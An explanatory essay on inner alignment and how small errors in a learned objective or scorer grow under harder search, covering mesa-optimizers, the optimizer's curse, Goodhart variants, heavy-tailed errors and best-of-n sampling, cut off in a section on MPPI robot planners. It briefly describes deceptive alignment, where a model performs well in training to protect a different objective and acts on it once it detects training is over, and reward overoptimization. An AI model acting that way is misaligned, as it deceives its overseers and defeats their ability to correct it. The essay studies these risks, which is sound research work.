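# How small errors in an AI system's learned goal grow as it searches or optimizes harder

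## What approximate alignment is and what it is said to predict

Machine learning builds a system by adjusting the parameters of a model, usually a neural network, until the model's outputs score well on some measure, such as the share of images a classifier labels correctly or the reward a game-playing program collects. Many trained models simply turn an input into an output, but a model could also come to generate several possible plans, estimate how good each one is, and act on the best. The standard by which such a model ranks its plans is something like a goal, and nothing in the training procedure guarantees that this standard matches the measure used in training. A common prediction is that small mismatches matter more the harder the system searches.

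### The objective in training and the objective in the model

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The base optimizer is the training algorithm, and the base objective is the measure it improves. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. A trained model that fits this definition is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is a proposed opposite of "meta"), and the objective its search uses is the mesa-objective. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure rather than its behaviour. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search itself; the person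 who designed it did the searching.

The base objective may differ from what the programmers want, which is called the outer alignment problem. The inner alignment problem is the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. For questions about search, it is convenient to set the outer problem aside by assuming that the base objective is what the programmers want.

Training acts on the mesa-objective only indirectly. On the simplifying assumption that the model finds the best policy for its own objective, Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship as

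$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that the model arrives at with them. The mesa-objective enters only through the policy it leads to, so any mesa-objective will do if its policy scores well on the training data. Their toy case is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in those mazes. With blue doors and other red objects about, the two objectives send the agent to different places.

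They expect search to appear mostly where tasks vary a lot, and sketch why in a small model. Training has $P$ bits of optimization to spend, one bit being enough to halve the set of candidates. Producing a model that can do $x$ bits of searching on each task costs $f(x)$, and training spreads the remainder over $N$ kinds of task that each need a different policy. Each task then receives

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

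bits in total. When $N$ is large the first term is close to nothing and almost all the useful work has to come from $x$. They concede that the model makes many questionable assumptions. Still, if it is roughly right, the conditions that favour a learned search also favour a larger amount of it, which is the quantity that the prediction about small errors turns on.

### Kinds of pseudo-alignment

A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across situations. It is pseudo-aligned if the two agree on the training data but not robustly beyond it. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pseudo-alignment: proxy, suboptimality and approximate alignment.

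In proxy alignment, the model optimizes for something that is merely correlated with the base objective during training. For example, a robot trained to clean might have the mesa-objective of maximizing the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest source of dust is the floor, so the robot cleans well. In a house with potted plants, soil may be a quicker source, in which case the robot vacuums the plants.

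In suboptimality alignment, the mesa-objective may be badly wrong, but a defect in the model's reasoning keeps this from showing in its behavior. For example, a robot whose mesa-objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence cleans because it mistakenly believes that the dirt it cleans up is completely gone. The robot will stop cleaning if its world model improves enough to correct this mistake.

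A mesa-optimizer is approximately aligned if its mesa-objective and the base objective are approximately the same function, with some error because the model has to represent the objective internally instead of having a programmer write it in directly. The mesa-optimizer is not pursuing a substitute goal, and its alignment does not depend on a defect that happens to make it behave well. Hubinger and colleagues consider a base objective that the network cannot represent perfectly, so that even the best-aligned mesa-optimizer training could produce would have some error in its objective. To give an example that is not theirs, a cleaning robot might have an internal estimate of cleanliness that is right for nearly every surface but slightly too high for dark carpet.

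The argument that such errors will occur rests on model capacity, the range of algorithms and functions a model can express. A network's size puts a hard limit on the complexity of what it can represent. If the base objective exceeds that limit, robust alignment is impossible and approximate alignment is the best possible outcome. If the objective is within the limit but hard to capture, approximate alignment is still expected to be more likely than robust alignment. More capacity reduces the representation error but also makes training more likely to find a mesa-optimizer at all.

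In the comments on *The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019), the forum version of the same chapter, Rohin Shah suggested that, in general, whatever pushes training towards heuristics and proxies makes a mesa-optimizer less likely to appear, but makes any that does appear more likely to be pseudo-aligned. Hubinger agreed with this as a rule of thumb, but suspected that the effect of capacity was more complicated, likely easing some pseudo-alignment problems and possibly worsening others. If a bigger model both represents its objective more accurately and searches harder, the two changes have opposite effects, and the capacity argument alone isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

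Hubinger worries more about other kinds of pseudo-alignment than about approximate alignment. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he estimated that proxy alignment alone covers half the space of cases and described the other kinds as mostly edge cases, adding that the list was not exhaustive. His follow-up post, *More variations on pseudo alignment*, counts deceptive alignment as a fourth kind, in which the model performs well in training to protect a different objective from modification. The border between proxy and approximate alignment is also less sharp than the labels suggest, because a proxy that tracks the base objective very closely is, as a function, an approximation to it. The two differ in where the error comes from. Approximate alignment still deserves attention because it remains when training has otherwise gone as well as it could.

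### The prediction

The definition of approximate alignment does not mention how long or how deeply the model searches. Hubinger and colleagues link running time to bad behaviour only when they discuss other kinds of pseudo-alignment. Under suboptimality alignment, a model may at first find only a simple, acceptable strategy and then, after running for long enough, find a complicated, unacceptable one. Under deceptive alignment, a model might detect that training is over, and that it can pursue its own objective, partly because a run differs in length from those in training. Elsewhere they make two remarks that come closer to a claim about the strength of search, though neither is specifically about small errors of representation. They warn that unintended optimization could lead to extreme actions outside a system's intended scope, and they suggest in their conclusion that a learned algorithm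 that is not an optimizer might not push its objective so far that the outcomes stop being good.

The prediction combines the definition with Scott Garrabrant's claim in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), made a year before he co-wrote the paper, that strong optimization magnifies small errors. It is that if the task and the mesa-objective, with its small error, stay fixed while the search gets a larger budget (more candidate plans, more steps of lookahead or more time), the error will do more damage.

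The word "small" in that statement is imprecise, because the 2019 definition includes no measure of how close two objectives must be to count as approximately the same. Under some measures, the damage is limited no matter how hard the system optimizes. According to *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, a policy that is optimal for a slightly wrong reward function is "only slightly worse" by the true one, given a suitable definition of "slightly wrong". An error is more worrying when it is small on average over the situations in training but large in a few that training rarely covered, because a search for the highest score can end up in those few.

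The other word, "damage", could refer to any of three quantities. Let $U(x)$ be the true value of an option $x$ under the base objective, and let $V(x)$ be the value estimated by the scorer, the learned function that ranks the options. Let $x_V(n)$ be the option that a search with budget $n$ selects using $V$, and $x_U(n)$ the option it would select using a perfect scorer, which ranks by $U$.

- The score gap is $V(x_V(n)) - U(x_V(n))$, the amount by which the scorer overrates the option it led the system to choose.
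- The shortfall is $U(x_U(n)) - U(x_V(n))$, the true value lost, at that budget, through using the learned scorer in place of the perfect one.
- A decline is a fall in $U(x_V(n))$ as $n$ rises: the system does worse in absolute terms for having searched more.

Suppose the cleaning robot picks the plan its learned scorer rates highest. In a short search, the best plan it finds is truly worth 8, but it picks one worth 7 that scores 9. In a longer search, the best plan is worth 12, but it picks one worth 10 that scores 15. The score gap (score minus true worth) grows from 2 to 5, and the shortfall (the best plan's worth minus the chosen plan's) grows from 1 to 2, yet the house ends up cleaner. If the second plan had been worth only 5, the score gap would have been 10 and the shortfall 7, and the house would have ended up less clean than after the short search.

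A widening score gap can be harmless. A scorer that always outputs double the true value ranks every option correctly, so its shortfall is zero at any budget, even though its gap widens as the search finds better options. The shortfall can also keep growing with no gap on the selected plans, if the scorer underrates the best plans and is accurate about all the others.

Decline is the hardest of the three to produce. If a larger budget only adds options to those already under consideration, the highest available score and the highest available true value cannot fall, so a drop in the true value of the chosen option must widen both the gap and the shortfall. Either of those can widen without a decline. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes decline in this sense, where optimizing an imperfect proxy past a critical point lowers performance on the true objective. Its experiments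 often showed this across a wide range of environments and reward functions.

The quantities also differ in what an experimenter needs to measure them. Measuring the score gap requires estimates and true values in the same units, and measuring the shortfall requires rerunning the search with a perfect scorer. Measuring decline requires only the system's true performance at two budgets.

### Hand-written search as a stand-in

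Testing the prediction on an actual mesa-optimizer is difficult because an experimenter would have to show that the network performs search, find the mesa-objective inside it, and lengthen the search without changing anything else. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and noted that the limits of interpretability made it hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimizer. Two years later, on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger said he had no idea how often trained networks were mesa-optimizers, but guessed that most systems of the time were not.

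Most of the evidence therefore comes from programs in which people wrote the search and training supplied only the scorer. The standard example is AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi. Its hand-written search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, explores possible sequences of moves, while a trained network guides the search and evaluates positions. Experimenters can change the search budget of such a program and get the scorer's estimate for any option. If the task's true value can be computed, they can also replace the scorer with a perfect one.

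A program that combines hand-written search with a learned scorer is known to be an imperfect stand-in for a learned optimizer. Its scorer can be trained directly to predict the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues count this as an advantage, because training then favours accurate predictions even where an inaccurate one would have led to a good policy. A mesa-objective is not corrected directly, so its errors could be larger or stranger than those of a trained scorer. On the other hand, training shapes a mesa-objective together with the search that uses it. Errors that the search exploits during training reduce reward and will tend to disappear, at least at the search budget used in training. A scorer fitted to a fixed set of examples does not get this correction. Experiments with hand-written search could therefore overstate or understate the size of the effect in a learned optimizer,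 although selection by a wrong score works the same way in both.

Even when a scorer is trained directly, Hubinger and colleagues caution that "a learned model of the base objective will still be underdetermined off-distribution". Many different functions fit the training examples equally well but disagree elsewhere, and a larger search budget gives the system more chances to reach the places where they disagree. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2025 conference paper, shows mathematically that on some realistic data distributions, a learned reward function can have low error and still lead to a policy with high regret. Regret is the true value that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. (The shortfall is a similar measure, but it makes the comparison at an equal search budget.) Similar problems persist under policy regularization, which is common in training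 language models on human feedback and penalizes a policy for straying far from a reference policy. Low error on examples like those in training is therefore weak evidence about the options that a harder search will select, so a test of the prediction has to measure the true value of the selected options at each search budget.

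## How choosing by a slightly wrong score magnifies the error

Garrabrant's argument in *Optimization Amplifies* rests on two small examples with random numbers. In the first, someone draws numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw lands above 4 about once in 32,000 tries. (Garrabrant's figure of 0.006% is twice as high because it also counts draws below −4.) The largest of a million draws is almost always above 4. Selection makes rare errors more likely in the same way as rare merits. If a scorer badly overrates one option in 32,000, a search through a million options will include about 30 badly overrated ones.

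In the second example the numbers come evenly from the interval between 0 and 1, and the search picks the one furthest from a target. For a target of 0.499 the furthest possible number is 1, and for 0.501 it is 0. Whichever target applies, the winner is always either the largest or the smallest number drawn. With $n$ draws and a target of 0.499, the chance that the largest one wins is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.998)^n$$

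The largest number wins 51% of the time with ten draws and 93% of the time with a thousand. With ten thousand draws, it loses about once in a billion tries. If the target is 0.501 instead, the chances of winning and losing are swapped. So moving the target by 0.002 hardly affects a weak search but reverses the result of a strong one.

The reversal loses less value than it appears to, though. Suppose the true value of a number between 0 and 1 is its distance from 0.501, and the scorer measures distance from 0.499. A strong search picks a number close to 1, which has a true value of about 0.499. With a perfect scorer, it would have picked a number close to 0, which has a true value of about 0.501. The error moves the choice across almost the whole interval but lowers its true value by only about 0.002.

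Something similar holds for any error with a ceiling. If the scorer $V$ never differs from the true value $U$ by more than $\varepsilon$ on any option, then the option $x_V$ that it picks and the truly best candidate $x_U$ satisfy

$$U(x_V) \;\ge\; V(x_V) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; V(x_U) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; U(x_U) - 2\varepsilon$$

The middle step holds because $x_V$ has the highest score of all the options searched. The shortfall therefore never exceeds $2\varepsilon$, however many options there are. A small error can lead to a large shortfall only if it is small on average but large on some options.

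### The optimizer's curse

The simplest error of that kind is random noise. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered a decision maker who estimates the value of several alternatives and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen alternative will on average be too high. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a two-step proof, which in the notation used here is

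$$V(x_V) - U(x_V) \;\ge\; V(x_V) - U(x_U) \;\ge\; V(x_U) - U(x_U)$$

The first step holds because no alternative is truly better than $x_U$, and the second because no alternative scores higher than $x_V$. The right-hand side averages zero because the true values alone determine $x_U$ and the estimate of its value is unbiased. The score gap on the left therefore averages at least zero.

In one of Smith and Winkler's examples, which Ben-Haim reproduces, three alternatives are all worth 0 and each estimate has an error with standard deviation 1. The alternative with the highest estimate is chosen, and its estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. With ten alternatives, this score gap grows to 1.54. The shortfall is zero in both cases, because no other choice would have been worth more.

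Disappointment is smaller when the alternatives differ more in true value. If the three are worth −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the decision maker finds the best one 73% of the time. If they are spaced 3 apart, the average disappointment is 0.07 and the success rate is 98%. (Both disappointment figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007; the original paper had 0.22 instead of 0.54.) Errors that the estimates share also do less harm. If every plan for developing an oil field uses the same mistaken figure for the amount of oil, the mistake raises or lowers the estimates for all the plans together and favours none of them.

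The same reasoning carries over to a search through $n$ options. Let true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let each score equal the true value plus an independent normal error with standard deviation $s$. The scores then have standard deviation $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. Write $m$ for the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. The winning score averages $m\sqrt{1+s^2}$. Only a share $1/(1+s^2)$ of the variation in scores comes from true value, so an option with score $v$ is worth $v/(1+s^2)$ on average. This gives

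$$\text{true value} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}, \qquad \text{score gap} = \frac{s^2\,m}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}, \qquad \text{shortfall} = m\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right)$$

For $s = 0.5$ the numbers are as follows, each rounded separately.

| Options searched | True value, perfect scorer | Winning score | True value, noisy scorer | Score gap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
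| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.31 | 3.44 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 | 0.51 |

The score gap and the shortfall both nearly double, so a harder search does magnify the error in those two senses. But the true value of the chosen option also rises, because the noisy scorer always obtains about 89% of what a perfect one would, which grows as the search gets harder. Much worse noise wastes most of the search effort, but searching harder still never lowers the true value of the chosen option. With $s = 3$, where the error is three times as variable as the true value it obscures, the chosen option's true value rises from 0.79 to 1.54 over the same range.

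Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation using Bayes' rule. In the example above, this means dividing every score by $1+s^2$, which removes the score gap. The shortfall stays the same, because dividing every score by the same number does not change which option ranks first. The remedy improves the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 4 with an error of standard deviation 1 shrinks to 2, while a score of 3 with an error of standard deviation 0.5 shrinks to 2.4, so it now ranks first.

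### A rare, large error

Another scorer might be exactly right about 999 options in 1,000 and overrate the remaining one by 10. True values are again normally distributed, and the overrated options are chosen at random.

This scorer is the better of the two by the usual measures. Its mean squared error is 0.1, compared with 0.25 for the noisy scorer with $s = 0.5$, and its correlation with true value is 0.95, compared with 0.89. A tester who checked it on 500 random options would more likely than not find no mistakes.

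In a search, however, an overrated option wins whenever the candidates include one, because no ordinary option can make up ten points. If there is exactly one, its true value averages 0, like that of an option picked at random. If there are several, they all have the same bonus, so the search picks the best of them. This table averages the results over the number of overrated options among the candidates.

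| Options searched | Chance that the winner is overrated | True value, perfect scorer | True value, flawed scorer | Score gap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.54 | 1.52 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.51 | 2.27 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.24 | 1.37 | 6.3 | 1.87 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 3.85 | 1.50 | 10.0 | 2.35 |

Here the true value peaks at about 2.3 somewhere between 100 and 200 options, then falls to about 0.9 near 2,500. A search through 10,000 options yields about the same true value as a search through 10.

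After the drop, the true value of the chosen option rises again, because a large enough search finds many overrated options and picks the best of them. With a million candidates, about a thousand are overrated, and the winner's true value is roughly 3.2, the same as a perfect scorer would get from a thousand candidates. Measuring true performance at only two search sizes can therefore miss the drop. For example, comparing 100 candidates with 1,000,000 would show only an improvement.

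The recovery depends on the overrated options varying in value as much as the others. If they were all worth −1, the value of the chosen option would settle at −1.

### Regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four mechanisms, and the two numerical examples above closely fit two of them.

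Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a score also selects for the difference between the score and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) model the score as the goal plus normal noise, as in the noisy scorer, and regard the effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when options with extreme scores differ from the ordinary options on which the score was accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways for this to come about. The scorer may be a simplification that fits well in the observed range, as when someone fits a low-degree polynomial to a curve whose higher-order terms are negligible there and large elsewhere. Or the relationship itself may change past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design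 allows for. They write the second case as

$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{where } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{where } M > a \end{cases}$$

with $G$ the goal and $M$ the measure. The scorer with the rare defect almost exactly satisfies this equation with $x = 0$, $y = -10$ and $a = 5$. An option that scores below 5 is worth its score, and one that scores above 5 is almost certainly worth 10 less.

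Demski and Garrabrant call the regressional form the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule can be used to correct it. They compare the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and expect the extremal form to be harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up. Someone who knew about the defect in the example could subtract 10 from every score above 5 and recover nearly all the lost value. Applying Bayes' rule would give exactly that correction. But the evidence for it comes from the one option in a thousand that ordinary sampling seldom reaches, so the defect is hard to anticipate.

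The remaining two forms require more than choosing from a fixed set of options. In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks its connection with the goal, and in adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) thought the language models of the time were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that their measured curves might not hold for models capable of such strategies.

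### Light and heavy tails

Whether a very high score is good news depends on what most often produces very high scores. Suppose a system answers a question correctly half the time, and that a correct answer gets one extra point from the scorer on top of a random error. An answer then arrives with an enormous score $s$. Either it is correct and the error was $s-1$, or it is wrong and the error was $s$. The odds that it is correct are therefore

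$$\frac{p(s-1)}{p(s)}$$

where $p$ is the density of the error. What happens to this ratio as $s$ grows depends on how quickly $p$ falls off.

- For a normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$ the ratio is $e^{(2s-1)/2\sigma^2}$, which grows without limit. An extreme score makes it nearly certain that the answer is correct.
- For a Laplace error, with density proportional to $e^{-|x|/b}$, the ratio is $e^{1/b}$ at every high score. With $b = 1$ the odds stay at about 2.7 to 1, so the system is right 73% of the time and further search does not improve on that.
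- For an error whose density falls as a power of $x$, the ratio tends to 1. An extreme score is then no evidence at all, and the system is right half the time, as it would have been without searching.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the general version for best-of-n, where the system draws $n$ options and picks the one with the highest score. They assume that true value has an upper limit and that the error is independent of true value. As $n$ grows, the true value of the chosen option approaches its maximum if the error is normal and a plateau if the error follows a Laplace distribution. If the error is heavy-tailed, the true value rises at first, because a moderate search does better than random, and then falls back to the average for a random option.

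Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), treat the case where true value has no upper limit. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. In one of their models, optimization means accepting only options whose score exceeds a threshold $t$, and $t$ then goes to infinity. They prove two results about the expected true value of what remains:

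- It returns to the average over all options if the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense and the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.
- It grows without limit if the chance of the error exceeding $t+1$, divided by the chance of its exceeding $t$, goes to zero.

Normal errors meet the second condition, but Laplace errors do not. Both results assume that the error is independent of true value and that true value has a finite mean. Kwa and his co-authors acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice and that the intuitive ways of weakening this assumption make the result false.

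The largest error grows faster with the number of draws when errors have heavier tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tails by a number $\theta$, where the chance of exceeding $t$ falls roughly as $e^{-t^\theta}$. Normal distributions have $\theta = 2$, and smaller numbers mean heavier tails. The largest of $n$ draws grows as $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Going from a hundred draws to a million triples $\log n$, which multiplies the largest normal value by a little under 2 and the largest error with $\theta = 1/2$ by about 9, so with enough draws the highest scores are nearly all error.

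These theorems describe a limit that a real search may never approach. The scorer with the rare defect has errors of at most 10, which is as light as a tail can be, yet true value loses more than half its peak before eventually rising without limit. Heavy-tailed errors can show the opposite pattern. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from Student's t-distribution, whose tails get lighter as its degrees of freedom increase. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, true value peaked and then fell within 512 draws at every correlation they tried. With 30, it rose throughout, although the theorem guarantees that it eventually falls. They conclude that a rising curve should never be extrapolated past the largest budget tested.

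Kwa and his co-authors also checked the tails of the score distributions of two reward models, which are networks trained to score text. One of them, Starling 7B, gave roughly normal scores to 16,000 texts generated by a chat model. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for high-scoring strings and found only modest scores on very improbable text. A light-tailed score is evidence of a light-tailed error, but not proof, and they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

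### Errors that depend on how good the option is

Treating a learned scorer's error as independent of a plan's true quality is a strong assumption. A network trained on many good plans and few terrible ones may well be less accurate about the terrible ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and sort outcomes by what happens as the threshold on the score rises:

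| Outcome | Relation of score to goal among selected options | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positively correlated | Goes to its maximum |
| Benign | Correlation goes to zero | Still goes to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Goes to its minimum |

When goal and error are jointly normal, Majka and El-Mhamdi find the benign outcome whether or not the two depend on each other, provided that the goal varies more than the error. If the goal has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, the expected goal among options scoring above a high threshold $t$ is approximately

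$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\,t$$

With $a = 1$, $b = 0.25$ and $c = 0$ this is $0.8\,t$, which matches the noisy scorer above. The expression is negative only if $a + c$, the covariance between the goal and the score, is negative. Better options would then tend to get lower scores, which a tester would notice before running any search. Under joint normality, a scorer that is positively correlated with the goal does not become harmful as the search gets harder.

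The other case pairs an exponentially distributed goal value with a heavy-tailed error, linked so that large errors tend to fall on options with a low goal value. As selection gets stronger, the expected goal value falls to zero, the lowest it can be, whereas an independent error would only have returned it to average. Surprisingly, within this family, a lighter tail makes the goal value fall faster, because which options get the large errors matters more here than how heavy the tail is.

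Error can dominate the choice even without heavy tails. Gui and colleagues consider normal errors whose standard deviation varies with the option's true value. As the search grows, the true value of the chosen option approaches the level where errors vary most. If bad options have the noisiest scores, the search ends up selecting them and does worse than random choice. In their simulations, true values were spread evenly between about −1.73 and 1.73, and the chosen option's true value fell by as much as 1.94 from its peak, to below the level of random choice. One scorer that failed in this way still had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

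Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out at what budget the trouble starts for questions with right and wrong answers. Let right answers have normal scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong ones $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

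$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

This is a rough scale, not the exact optimum, and it is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread between right and wrong answers. Suppose their average scores are 1 apart and right answers have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 samples. With 1.25 it comes at about 3,000. With 1.1 it comes at around $5 \times 10^{21}$, far more than anyone could draw, so a scorer that is certain to fail in the limit can still be safe at any practical number of samples.

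### Measuring optimization pressure

The number of samples is a natural measure of effort for best-of-n, but it doesn't apply to a policy that training has pushed towards high scores. A common measure for both is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the distribution $P$ of choices after optimization and the distribution $Q$ before it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

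It is zero when optimization has changed nothing and grows as $P$ concentrates on options that were improbable under $Q$. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

For best-of-n the value follows from ranks alone. Let $u$ be an option's quantile by score, so that $u = 0.99$ means that it beats 99% of options. Before selection $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. An option at quantile $u$ wins if the other $n-1$ all fall below it, which gives the winner's quantile the density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is then

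$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du \;=\; \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) \;=\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

since $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ under that density. A search through 100 options comes to 3.6 nats, and one through a million to 12.8. Pressure measured in this way grows slowly with effort.

The formula assumes that no two options tie, and it can be far off when they do. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that amounts to two equally likely outputs, where best-of-n can do no more than always return the better one. The true divergence therefore never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula goes to infinity as $n$ grows. For discrete outputs it is safer to treat the formula as an upper bound, as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) does.

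KL divergence also gives a rough idea of when a rare defect will matter. Moving all choices into a region that originally held a fraction $\delta$ of them requires a KL divergence of $\log(1/\delta)$ nats. For the defect that affects one option in a thousand, this is 6.9 nats. Best-of-1,000 reaches 5.9 nats, and most of its winners already had the defect. A defect a thousand times rarer requires only about twice the divergence.

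Training on human feedback usually penalizes a policy for straying from the reference policy, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that a low divergence does not protect against errors in the score if the score has a heavy tail, because a policy can then reach any average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves almost the same as the reference policy but produces an output with a huge score $x$ about once in $x$ times. This raises the average score substantially, while the divergence and the true value barely change. If the score is light-tailed, a small divergence allows only a small gain in score. They add that the policies they describe for the heavy-tailed case are one family of high scorers among many, and that actual training may lead to a different one.

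Zhang and colleagues propose penalizing Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence. Rényi divergence generalizes KL divergence and can weigh large increases in probability more heavily. They prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the expected score finite for the heavy tails they consider, while a limit on KL divergence may not.

In several formal results, an intermediate amount of optimization pressure is best. The bound in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) has one term for the gain from optimizing and another for the scorer's error, and when the error is not zero, the best setting for one term is not the best for the other. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable optimizer causes a catastrophe unless the people specifying its reward convey an astronomical amount of information about what they want.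 With some imperfect rewards, though, a sufficiently limited optimizer still improves on the status quo. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law.

### Which errors waste value and which destroy it

A single curve settles whether best-of-n can decline. Let $Q(u)$ now be the average true value of options at quantile $u$ of the score. Since the winner's quantile has density $nu^{n-1}$, the expected true value of the winner is

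$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,nu^{n-1}\,du$$

As $n$ grows, this average puts nearly all its weight on roughly the top $1/n$ of scores. Gui and colleagues prove that true value can fall as $n$ rises only if $Q$ falls somewhere, and that it cannot change direction more often than $Q$ does. For the noisy scorer, $Q$ rises throughout, so its errors only waste search. For the scorer with the rare defect, $Q$ rises until the 99.9th percentile, drops abruptly to the value of the worst overrated options, and then rises through the better ones. True value likewise rises, falls and recovers as $n$ grows.

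Three properties of a scorer's error determine whether a higher score still goes with a higher true value among the options it rates highest: how large the error can get, whether large errors become common faster than real merit as scores increase, and whether large errors fall mainly on poor options. If the error is always small, the shortfall is small too, and the other two properties matter little. If large errors occur but merit increases as fast as they do, part of the search effort is wasted. Once high scores come mainly from error, further search lowers the true value of the chosen option, and can make it worse than a random choice if the overrated options are worse than average.

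How often the error occurs determines how large the budget $n$ must be before these effects become visible. Gui and colleagues show that changing $Q$ only in the top fraction $\delta$ can alter the result by at most $n\delta$ times the range of true values, so the change has little effect until $n$ approaches $1/\delta$.

Average accuracy doesn't determine any of these properties, so a mesa-objective could match the base objective very closely on average and still be of either kind. Garrabrant made a similar point when he wrote that strong optimization calls for people who can tell 99.99% from 100%. The scorer with the rare defect was right 99.9% of the time, but in a search through a thousand options, the remaining 0.1% decided most of the outcomes.

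## Robot planners that search against a learned reward or value function

Simulated robots are convenient for testing this reasoning because the simulator can compute any plan's true value. One widely used planner also has a single parameter that controls how strongly the search favours the highest-scoring plans.

### How MPPI plans

The planner is called model predictive path integral control, or MPPI. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used it to drive a one-fifth-scale car at speed around a dirt track. It repeats the same steps many times a second:

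1. Take a current plan, which is a sequence of actions for the next few seconds, and make many copies of it with random noise added to the actions.
2. Simulate each copy and add up the reward (or cost) it collects.
3. Give each copy a weight that depends on its score.
4. Average the copies using these weights, and execute only the first action of the result.
5. Observe where the robot has ended up, move the rest of the plan forward by one step, and start again from there.

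Williams and colleagues give the example of sampling 1,200 plans, each 2.5 seconds long, forty times a second. If plan $i$ has score $V_i$, its weight is

$$\frac{e^{V_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{V_j/\lambda}}$$

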